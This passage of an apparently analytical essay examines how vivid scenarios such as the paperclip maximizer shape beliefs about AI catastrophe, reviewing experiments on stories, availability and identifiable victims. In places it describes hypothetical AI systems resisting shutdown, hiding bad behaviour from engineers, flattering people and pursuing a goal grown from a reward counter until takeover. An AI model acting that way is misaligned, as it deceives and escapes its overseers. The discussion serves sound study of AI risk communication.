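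The more absorbed readers were in the story, the more they agreed with the beliefs it implied. That correlation alone could mean that people who already held those beliefs found the story more absorbing. But in the last experiment, which had 258 participants and a different story, Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people agreed less with its implied beliefs.

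Absorbed readers may be less inclined to argue with what they read. In one experiment, they also noticed fewer false notes in the text. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* reports that, among 152 students who read a story about a gay man at a fraternity reunion, the more absorbed ones found it more realistic. That result is only a correlation, and they may have become absorbed because the story seemed realistic.

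Green and Brock also told some readers that the story was fact and others that it was fiction. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed afterwards. A warning that an AI scenario is only an illustration is therefore unlikely to reduce the scenario's influence on readers' beliefs much. Readers may remember that the events are invented and still come away with a different view of what is likely.

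It is less clear how long such changes last. In a review of this research, Green and Appel (2024) write that stories change people "at least temporarily". The findings also apply to some AI hypotheticals much more than to others. By Green and Brock's definition, a narrative needs a plot with a beginning, middle and end, and something unresolved that keeps the reader going. The story of Sable has these, but a one-line example about paperclips gives a reader almost nothing to become absorbed in.

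### Risks that are hard to picture

If people judge an event likely because they can easily imagine it, they should judge it unlikely when they try to imagine it and struggle. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. They told students about an illness supposedly spreading on campus. The symptoms described to some students were easy to imagine, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, while those described to others were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation.

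Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought themselves more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. But students who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought themselves *less* likely to catch it than those who only read about them. They apparently took the difficulty of imagining the symptoms as a sign that they were safe.

The same thing happens with memory. People asked to recall twelve times they were assertive rate themselves as less assertive than people asked to recall twelve times they were unassertive. Twelve examples are hard to recall, and people seem to give more weight to that difficulty than to the examples.

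An unfamiliar danger can therefore seem too unlikely for the same reason that a vivid one seems too likely. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of people managing land on flood plains, who treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as about the worst that could happen. They also suggest that people in a conflict think of their own plans more easily than their opponent's, and so expect the opponent to show less initiative than they do. Someone imagining a struggle with a hostile AI might make the same mistake and assume it would do nothing to avoid being switched off.

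AI risk is especially exposed to this problem because the systems in question would, by definition, plan better than people. A reader who tries to work out how such a system could defeat humanity may well fail, and may then conclude that it couldn't. That would be a mistake even if the danger didn't sound absurd, just as it would be a mistake for a chess beginner to conclude that he will probably beat a grandmaster because he can't see how he would lose.

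The comparison works only because everyone knows that grandmasters beat beginners. Nobody has a similar record for superintelligent machines, so a reader's failure to imagine an AI's winning plan isn't evidence that one exists, though it isn't good evidence against one either.

### Vividness by itself does very little

Taylor and Thompson (1982), in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, reviewed the experiments and found surprisingly little support for the idea, once accepted by psychologists, that vivid messages generally persuade people better than dull ones. Concrete language and added pictures usually made no difference to people's judgments. Descriptions of individual cases did tend to outweigh statistics, but Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness was the reason. They thought vividness might matter mainly when several messages compete for attention.

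Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988) asked, in *The Vividness Effect*, why the belief that vivid messages persuade more was so popular when the evidence for it was so weak. They found that colorful language did not make messages more persuasive to the people who heard them, but those people expected it to persuade others. Critics who say that gripping stories have scared the public about AI may likewise be assuming that because a story is gripping, it must have persuaded somebody.

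A later meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled the results of many experiments that compared people who had been exposed to a story with people who had not. The correlation between exposure and agreement with the story was 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes. A correlation of 0.17 is small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person exposed to the story would agree with it more about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if stories had no effect.

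That result shows that stories persuade better than nothing, but a critic of AI hypotheticals needs to know whether they persuade better than plain arguments or data. Allen and Preiss (1997) found that statistics were slightly more persuasive than stories, with a correlation of about 0.10. In *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that which is more persuasive depends on how emotionally involved people are. Stories did better when the subject was a severe threat, a matter of health or something that affected people personally, and statistics did better otherwise. It is unclear which would do better for AI catastrophe, because it is as severe as a threat can be but feels remote to most people.

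These findings don't contradict the experiments on availability and added causes, because those experiments didn't vary how colorful the writing was. Carroll changed which winner people imagined, and the forecasters in Istanbul read a single plain sentence about an invasion of Poland. Asking writers on AI to be drier therefore won't solve the problem. A bulleted list that gives an AI a plausible motive and a sequence of steps could mislead readers as much as a thriller does, and would probably arouse less suspicion.

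### The debunking argument

Someone could use this research to argue that belief in AI catastrophe as a whole is unjustified, on the grounds that people hold it because of vivid stories and the vividness of a story has nothing to do with whether it is true. Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*, because it challenges the way people came to hold a belief instead of the belief itself.

Vivid stories alone don't explain the belief that AI will wipe out humanity. Enormous audiences have seen films about murderous machines, and most of those people did not come to believe it. The effects in the experiments are also fairly modest. Adding an invasion of Poland to the scenario roughly tripled the forecasters' average estimate. If a story about AI did the same, it would raise an estimate of 1% to about 3%, which is a serious distortion but doesn't explain why some people say 50%.

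Believers can also defend their view by stating the premises about goals and power without mentioning paperclips, or by citing experiments like the 19 that Uuk and colleagues reviewed. These may be poor grounds, but a critic has to examine the premises and the experiments to show that. The debunking argument was attractive because it seemed to make this unnecessary.

The critic can reasonably reply that many believers may have come across a gripping story first and considered the premises later, when catastrophe already seemed likely to them. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a compelling scenario makes it harder to think of others, particularly ones that end differently. If that is right, the stories may have influenced how convincing the premises seem, and the "other grounds" are less independent than they look. This version of the argument allows for other causes of the belief, but it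 needs evidence that people who have read the stories judge the premises more generously. Experiments on how people respond to the stories themselves don't provide that evidence.

Vividness can be a guide to truth. Tversky and Kahneman call availability an "ecologically valid clue" because common events are usually easier to recall or imagine than rare ones. Someone who finds it easier to picture a car crash than a plane crash has good reason to think that car crashes are more common. The clue works because people encounter examples roughly in proportion to how often things happen.

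Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, though, so the examples that come to mind are those invented by novelists, film-makers and philosophers. The coherence of their stories is weak evidence that the underlying idea is sound, since there are also plenty of coherent stories about time travel. The claim is therefore close to true for AI catastrophe.

But if ease of imagining is a bad guide to whether AI will destroy humanity, people who dismiss the danger because they can't picture it have no better reason than people who accept it because they can. Someone who has searched hard for a way it could happen and found none has a better reason to doubt it, provided that such a search would probably have found one if it existed.

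Even if both premises were true, they would only justify returning to the estimate a person held before the vivid story. Suppose a woman gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance, reads a gripping novel about it, and then gives it 15%. If the novel is no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), she should go back to 5%. She has no reason to go to zero, because learning that a story misled her is not evidence that AI is safe.

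Now suppose she finds new experimental evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%. That is almost as high as her estimate after reading the novel, but she now has a reason for it. The novel's biasing influence showed that her belief needed independent support. She now has that support, so the critic has to argue that it is bad.

A believer who wants to know how much a story has influenced her can borrow a method from Tversky and Kahneman. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. 65% of people gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When the questions asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, only 25% did. When people were also asked how many of the men were over 55, 11% did.

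The believer could imagine 100 futures in which companies build superintelligence, then write down how many end with AI destroying humanity by any route and how many end with AI destroying it roughly as Sable did. If the second number is larger, she has made a mistake. She could correct it by lowering the second number or raising the first, but she can't tell from the psychology of judgment which correction is right.

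## Experiments on stories about AI risk

Since 2024, several teams have tested texts about AI on the public, AI researchers and a lecture audience. Most then asked people how worried they were or how much they agreed with a claim.

### One victim or many

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people would mail many small donations for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, yet hardly react to news that a tax shortfall would cause more deaths in hospitals. Psychologists call this the *identifiable victim effect*, the tendency to do more for identified people in danger than for the same number of people known only as a statistic. The effect is a problem for anyone writing about AI catastrophe, which would have billions of victims who can't yet be identified.

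Ward, Noetel and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in stories about AI. They used ChatGPT to draft short texts on risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each text came in two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The team edited the texts to keep features such as length and tone the same. They recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia through an online panel, and measured each person's concern about AI risks before and after they read one text.

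Every story raised concern, and those about one victim raised it more than the others did. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but tiny, at 0.06 points on the concern scale. Readers also rated the stories about one victim as more vivid. The team used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in concern was due to vividness. Vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. The team concluded that single victims raise concern because they make a risk more vivid.

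That conclusion is less well supported than the finding it explains. The researchers assigned each person a story at random, but they couldn't control how vivid each person found it. Someone alarmed by a story for another reason might have called it vivid afterwards.

An older study gives another reason for doubt. In *Explaining the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) pointed out that a named victim differs from a statistical one in several ways, and they tested these differences separately. To test vividness, they described a road accident with one badly injured victim. In one version the victim was "a person", and in the other she was a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Of 85 people who rated how important each rescue was, 8 gave the secretary priority, 13 gave the anonymous victim priority, and 64 rated them equally.

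Jenni and Loewenstein suspected that something about the secretary had put people off, so they tried again with a man or woman trapped in a car park after an earthquake. They invented eight victims with randomly chosen ages and jobs. Some of the 121 participants read only that someone was trapped, others read a description with quotations from relatives, and others also saw a photograph. People said they cared slightly more about the victim when they read the description alone, and least when they also saw a photograph, but neither difference was statistically significant.

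The share of a group that a rescue would save had a much clearer effect. One road-safety program would save 25 of the 50,000 people killed on American roads each year, and another would save all 25 people killed each year at a single interchange. The second program was rated as more important by 44 people, while 13 preferred the first. The preference was just as strong among people who compared the two side by side, so they apparently stood by it on reflection. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that a single victim moves people mainly because one person is a whole group that will die without help.

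Their account could also explain the AI result. When Ward and colleagues replaced statistics with a single victim, they changed both the vividness of the story and the share of the group that came to harm. But Jenni and Loewenstein had only 35 to 41 people in each condition of the earthquake test, far too few to detect a difference as small as 0.06 points. A better test would add a third version that describes one victim in language as flat as the statistics.

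The answer affects how to write about extinction. If vividness matters, a writer has to invent someone like the secretary for readers to care about. But if the share of the group matters, "everyone on earth dies" may already have the full effect without any names, since the victims are also 100% of the group. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The most compelling text in Ward's study, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one set in an imagined future. The others came from news reports. This fits Green and Brock's finding that readers respond to a story in much the same way whether or not they believe it is true. But with only one such story, we can't tell whether people were responding to the invented future or to the nerve agent.

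### Readers who already know the subject

A story might have less effect on people who know a lot about AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning research, and got 111 replies. Each respondent rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read one of four texts and rated the statements again. One text was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The others were Russell's essay on myths and moonshine, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

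Opinions shifted slightly toward concern after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts did not differ significantly in their effect. Readers found Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing. One respondent complained that one text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field thinks the experts' opinions hardly changed because they belong to settled worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The survey was too small to show this. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text. If Aschenbrenner's scenario had the effect on beliefs that Braddock and Dillard found for stories in general, a correlation of 0.17, a comparison between two groups of 22 would detect it only about one time in five.

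The survey did find that experts' opinions were related to what they already knew. Only 21% said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. It could also be that people who are already worried read more about the arguments. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, who would know the term and worry about the risk because of their jobs.

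In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Greg Kestin, the Harvard physicist who interviewed him on stage, surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In both surveys, people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

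Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the change depended on how much they already knew:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

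(One more person had heard nothing at all about the subject.)

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change was due to the arguments. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour thinking about extinction, or because they could tell what the speaker hoped they would say. An equally good speaker on the other side might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates. Soares also had a stake in the result, as the speaker, a co-author of both the book and the study, and the president of an institute that campaigns on the issue.

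Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unimpressed were more likely to leave early, the average rise is also too high. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when people whose minds had just changed may have been more inclined to say they had known little beforehand. The 20% of experts who moved down were two people.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the newcomers. Nine of the 15 newcomers changed their answer, all upward. If each of the nine had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of nine rises would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. If they had been certain to go up, the chance would be 1. The ratio therefore supports the claim that newcomers tended to raise their estimates, but it isn't evidence about AI and has no bearing on whether they were right to. It is also the largest ratio these answers could give, because the calculation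 uses the hypothesis that fits them best, chosen after they were known.

Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because they were easiest to sway, or because they were responding reasonably to new information. Someone who hears of the treacherous turn for the first time has a reason to revise her estimate, whereas an expert has already taken it into account. Both explanations predict large changes among newcomers and small ones among experts, so we can't tell from the table which is right.

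### Effects on other opinions about AI

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with opening paragraphs, all about catastrophe, all about present harms or all about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in how it was written.

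The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effect on concern about present harms was inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. After correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, that result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

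The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which give no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes is more careful in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. The ratings also don't measure part of what critics are worried about. People can rate every risk highly, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so extinction could crowd out other subjects there even if no reader became less worried about them.

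It is also unclear what the capability question measured. Participants said how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. This wording doesn't separate the two, and someone could think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe but very unlikely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. But the effect they describe as consistent is the one on capability. The headlines may mostly have persuaded people that a catastrophe is possible, which is roughly what an invented case can legitimately do.

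On average, participants said existential risks would have about as much impact as present harms if they happened. That would be a strange opinion to hold about the end of humanity, which suggests that people didn't take every question literally. Some may have been expressing a general level of worry.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people think differently about AI after reading texts that describe it in human terms, such as how a model "thinks". To check that a single reading could change opinions at all, they gave some people excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. They analysed answers from 97 of these readers.

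The readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which work much like likelihood ratios, were about 147,000 to 1 in favour of a change in opinion about society and about 37 to 1 in favour of a change in confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI was inconclusive, although this belief is the closest to the usual story of an AI takeover.

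One explanation is the affect heuristic. If the articles made people like AI less, they would rate it lower overall whether or not they accepted any particular claim. A more mundane explanation is that the survey's wording about society stayed the same after the reading, but its questions about loss of control and safety testing changed. If one set of questions was easier to agree with, that could hide a real change or create a false one. The result for society doesn't have this problem, but like the Harvard survey, it compares people's answers only with their own earlier answers.

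In the main part of the experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 718 people neutral texts that described language models or recommendation systems either with or without human terms. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the wording made no detectable difference, and the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 measures. They suggest that a text's content matters more than its style. The experiment didn't test this directly, because the alarming articles differed from the neutral ones in both content and style. But the result agrees with the older finding that colourful language alone does little to persuade people.

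### Making a risk feel close

A story could also work by making a distant danger feel like the reader's own problem. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. The program asks for personal details, writes an opening scene based on them, and suggests a few words whenever the writer pauses. The topics were science funding and attacks on satellites, so the results apply to AI risk only by analogy.

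The first experiment had 1,007 American participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. Another read a professionally written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment had 894 participants and the same design, but its subject was a cyberattack on satellites.

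The researchers measured how close the risk felt and how much people supported policies to deal with it. This table gives the program's advantage over each alternative, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers usually vary):

| | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
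| Policy support, against the written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, against irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The program made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but its effect on policy support was more than three times as large for satellites. People can evidently feel that a problem is close without changing their minds much about what to do. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger effect for satellites because the subject divides Americans less. They also measured policy support with two questions in the first experiment and with seven, which were more sensitive, in the second, so some of the gap may come from better measurement.

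Among people who knew little about science funding, the program raised policy support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the written story, but it had almost no effect on those who knew more. Unlike the Harvard survey, this experiment had control groups, so it is better evidence that newcomers respond more to this kind of material.

Absorption in the story seemed to matter less than Green and Brock's work suggests. The program affected policy support mostly by making the risk feel closer, and it increased absorption only through that feeling of closeness. But this is another mediation analysis, with the same weakness as the one on vividness.

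If AI risk works the same way, a reader could finish a scenario feeling strongly that a takeover would wreck her own life, yet keep the same opinions on regulation. That should interest campaigners, whom *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) already advises to move away from extinction stories. Researchers would also have to measure belief directly, rather than infer it from how close a takeover feels. A reader may feel that a takeover is close because she can picture it on her own street, and still think it has a 1% chance of happening.

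### Concern is not accuracy

None of these studies can show whether a story made people's beliefs more accurate. They measured concern, agreement, felt closeness or a stated probability, all of which can rise even if the reader has learned nothing true. Campaigners and sceptics may disagree about whether such a rise is a success or a harm, but both would be judging it by opinions about AI they held before the experiment.

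The Harvard audience's average estimate, for example, rose by about six percentage points, but the survey data can't show whether this brought it closer to the right figure. It did if the right figure is 80%, but if it is 5%, the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the audience began far too high and ended higher.

Newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs with a greater sense of clarity. But a coherent story can increase confidence without adding evidence, and a newcomer who has just spent an hour on a hard subject might reasonably have become less sure.

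Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so researchers can't check people's estimates against the truth. They can check whether readers respond to good arguments more than to bad ones. If a vivid text makes a bad argument as convincing as a good one, it persuades readers without giving them evidence. Critics of vivid stories should expect that result, while defenders should expect vividness to help mainly when the argument is good.

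### Crossing vividness with the quality of the argument

An experiment could test this by giving each person a text that is either plain or vivid and makes either a weak or a strong argument. None of the studies above gave people a deliberately weak argument. Ward and colleagues varied the kind of victim, Hou and colleagues varied the wording, and Field used four texts that differed in almost every respect.

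The weak argument could be that a superintelligence would kill everyone because it would be able to, which is an example of the giant cheesecake fallacy. The strong argument would add a reason to expect this, such as instrumental convergence. The vivid versions would make the same two arguments in a story with a paperclip factory, an engineer and a city.

Researchers would then compare how far each text moved people's estimates. The numbers in this table are invented, and show the average rise in percentage points that three theories might predict:

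| Theory | Plain, weak | Plain, strong | Vivid, weak | Vivid, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness persuades whatever the argument | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Vividness helps people follow a good argument | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Vividness makes people dismiss the argument | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The important figure is the gap between the strong and weak arguments, which is 4 points in plain wording under every theory. In vivid wording, the gap stays at 4 under the first theory, grows to 8 under the second, and shrinks to 1 under the third. An experiment that tested only the strong argument could not distinguish the first two theories, since both predict a rise from 6 to 10. Testing the weak argument too would distinguish them, because the first theory predicts that vivid wording will make it as persuasive as the strong argument in plain wording.

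The hardest part would be agreeing on which arguments are strong. Sceptics may think the argument from instrumental convergence is weak too, and if they are right, a reader who ignores it is showing good judgment. The researchers could ask believers and sceptics to rate the arguments beforehand and keep only the pairs on which both sides agree. They should also include arguments that AI will be safe. Otherwise, a reader who is alarmed by anything would seem to respond well to the strong texts. A weak reassuring argument might be that AI will be good for humanity because it could cure cancer.

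Each of the four kinds of text would need several examples. With only one vivid story, researchers couldn't tell whether readers were responding to its vividness or to the particular engineer in it. Jenni and Loewenstein invented eight earthquake victims for the same reason. It would also help to ask people again a month later, since opinions that change right after reading may change back.

The experiment would have to be large because it measures a difference between two differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations in the gap, it would need about 780 people for each kind of text, or some 3,100 in total. Detecting a change half that size would take about 12,500. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had 4,800 participants, well over 3,100, but their three experiments together had fewer than 12,500.

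Researchers could measure accuracy directly in the same experiment by adding questions that will have an answer within a year, such as whether any AI developer will report that one of its systems broke out of a test environment. They could grade the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who moved from 50% to 70% after reading a story would improve from 0.25 to 0.09 if the event occurred and worsen to 0.49 if it didn't. Over many questions, the scores would show whether vivid texts made people better forecasters or just more alarmed, though a reader who forecasts next year's incidents well may still be wrong about extinction.

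## Caricature and the dismissal of AI risk as cartoonish

Most experiments on AI stories have tested whether alarming texts make people more worried. The second complaint about vivid cases is that they will have the opposite effect, because people will find paperclips and killer robots ridiculous and stop listening.

A *caricature* exaggerates a few features of its subject and omits the rest. Some caricatures are deliberate, as when Bostrom gave his machine one fixed goal and as much power as it needed, much as a physicist leaves friction out of a problem. Others arise in retelling, when people turn the machine into a servant that misreads an order or a robot that hates people. A writer can defend a deliberate simplification by restoring the missing details and showing that the conclusion still holds. A distortion introduced in retelling needs correcting, and advocates who have let one circulate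 for years are partly responsible for it.

### One goal and unlimited power

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. In the essay, Amodei objected to the "hidden assumption" that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He said Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much more complicated, with many humanlike motives picked up from human writing.

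Yudkowsky replied that a machine with the goals of making paperclips and staples, or a hundred such things, would be just as deadly as a machine with one goal. He said he and others had described a single goal because it is easier to explain.

To illustrate his point, suppose a machine has 1,000 units of metal, each of which can make one paperclip worth 2 points or one staple worth 3. Its best plan is to make 1,000 staples. If each extra item of the same kind is worth less than the last, it may do better to make some of each. If its score is the sum of the logarithms of the amounts of a hundred different trinkets, it will use 1% of the metal for each kind. None of these plans leaves any metal for people.

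The result changes if one of the hundred goals is that people live good lives. With the logarithmic score, the machine would devote 1% of its resources to them, and 1% of a galaxy is far more than the Earth. With a fixed number of points for each item, people would still get nothing unless helping them earned the most points for the resources used. So Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals matters little, but the result depends heavily on what the goals are and how quickly extra amounts lose value. His reply doesn't answer Amodei's point about humanlike motives, since most people's motives include some concern for other people. He would need a separate argument to show that a model's concern for people is too weak or too distorted to protect them.

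The assumption that the machine has unlimited power is easier to relax. In the usual telling, the machine improves its own intelligence until nobody can stop it. The Alignment Forum's entry on the case adds a version without this step, in which society has already automated so much that a machine of roughly human ability takes over the rest with some fairly narrow trick. That version assumes instead that people will have handed most of the economy over to machines first.

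### How an unintended goal became an order

In his March 2003 message, Yudkowsky described hostile AIs with nothing but "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to us only because of our own moral makeup. He didn't explain in that passage how a machine would acquire such a goal. In a paper that year, Bostrom attributed it to a mistake by the programmers. In his 2014 book, the machine is in charge of a factory. This makes its goal close to something a person might want, because factory owners want to produce paperclips.

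Later writers added a person who gives the order. In *The “Resource Exhaustion” AI Problem*, Miessler (2015), who had heard Bostrom on a podcast, described people telling a "toddler AI" that its purpose in life is to make paperclips. The AI answers "Yes, master" and takes over the world's computers and factories. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, the economist Gans (2018) traced the disaster to a "trivial or innocuous initial intent". In a version on HackerNoon, a chief executive finds no paperclips by the printer and asks for the AI to make sure the office never runs out, and an intern called Bob sets it up. *Let's make paperclips!*, by the computer scientist Arun, treats the case as an example of "poorly specified" AI, in which someone gives a machine a single objective.

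Some retellings kept the earlier point. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* calls the scenario "apparently silly" but explains that it is meant to show that AIs need not have humanlike motives. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* describes a computer game in which the player has to make as many paperclips as possible. The player acts as the machine and gets its goal from the rules, so the game involves no misunderstood order.

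Yudkowsky complained about the drift on Twitter in October 2022. When people replied with the version about a badly worded order, he said this was the misunderstanding he meant and called its lesson "false and not valuable". Elsewhere he called the idea of a paperclip-factory AI silly and a distortion of the original example.

In the version he prefers, a company tries to teach a research AI something sensible, such as following orders safely. Its engineers correct the bad behaviour they notice, but some survives where they can't see it. Eventually the system understands people well enough to tell them what they want to hear. After the company makes it more powerful, the system ends up pursuing a goal that grew out of some accident of training, such as a counter that recorded its rewards. The arrangement of matter that best satisfies this goal happens to be a tiny molecule shaped roughly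 like a paperclip.

This was probably not the original lesson. According to the entry's revision history, editors first described the case without saying which kind of failure it illustrated. They later renamed it the "squiggle maximizer" and stated as fact that the original lesson was an inner alignment failure, in which a system develops a goal that its makers never gave it. Another edit softened this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it. The softer wording fits the evidence better, because the 2003 passage is about how strange a machine's goal could be rather than how the machine gets it. Yudkowsky also waited almost twenty years to make his complaint widely known, while Bostrom and others were using a version much closer to the one he rejects.

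The drift still did some damage, because the story about an order invites the reply that a superintelligent machine would surely know what its owner meant. That is a good objection to Bob's printer project, but Bostrom's machine could understand its makers perfectly and still not care what they wanted. The story also implies that more careful instructions would prevent the disaster.

But "false and not valuable" is too harsh. The story about an order makes the same point as Russell's King Midas, and that is a serious worry even if Yudkowsky's worry is different.

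### The dismissal as an argument

People who dismiss AI risk because of the paperclips seldom spell out their reasoning. It seems to go like this:

1. The paperclip case is absurd.
2. The paperclip case is the argument for AI risk.
3. So there is no good argument for AI risk.

Calling the paperclip case "absurd" could mean that it is contradictory, that it is very unlikely, or only that it sounds silly. Nobody has found an obvious contradiction in it. It is very unlikely, as its defenders agree, and the Alignment Forum's entry gives this as a reason for choosing paperclips. An unlikely example can still illustrate a sound principle. A schoolbook customer who buys sixty watermelons is unlikely too, but the multiplication is still correct. Whether the case sounds silly depends partly on the listener.

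The second premise is false. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) states the case for AI risk without mentioning paperclips, as AI Impacts does. It starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal and from instrumental convergence, and adds that an AI might become far more intelligent by repeatedly improving itself. By the time people tried to correct the AI's goal, it would be too capable for them to regain control.

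A critic can attack any of these steps. The self-improvement step looks especially open to challenge, since Swoboda and colleagues say only that self-improvement "may" happen, but their last step assumes that it has. Challenging that step engages with the argument in a way that laughing at the paperclip example does not.

They also describe a route to catastrophe that does not require a machine with a bad goal. In 2022, researchers showed that an AI system for designing medicines could easily be turned to designing thousands of possible chemical weapons. Someone who wanted to kill a great many people could use such a system while it did exactly as it was told. This danger exists however absurd the paperclip maximizer is.

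Bostrom presented the paperclip case as part of a cartoonish sketch. If advocates had offered it as their best argument, a critic could reasonably infer from its failure that their other arguments are worse.

It isn't clear how many critics make the three-step argument in print. Swoboda and colleagues picked out the three objections they considered most popular in the media, and none of them is that the idea is absurd. They first discuss the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They also quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Her doubt amounts to rejecting the orthogonality thesis, and it deserves an argument in reply. The team doesn't claim that its list is complete, and one member, Uuk, works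 for an institute that campaigns on AI risk. The dismissal may be more common in conversation than in published criticism.

### "Nobody would build it"

A much better objection is that companies make money from systems that do many jobs, follow instructions and stop when told to. No one would buy a machine that put paperclips above obedience and human life, and any sensible engineer would give it an off switch. Developers also don't write a final goal into a language model, which starts by learning to imitate human text.

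AI Frontiers adds that, under the classic arguments, machines should have started to behave like maximizers as they became better at reasoning. Language models became excellent reasoners without doing so. The essay says it is hard to imagine Claude-4 or GPT-5 "neurotically counting and recounting" a pile of paperclips. This failed prediction is a reason to trust the classic arguments less.

Changing the goal answers the complaint that nobody wants that many paperclips. The Alignment Forum's entry gives the example of a machine whose goal is to eliminate cancer, which could succeed by killing everyone who might get it. Plenty of people would like to build a machine that cures cancer. But the example doesn't explain why anyone would build a machine with no other goal.

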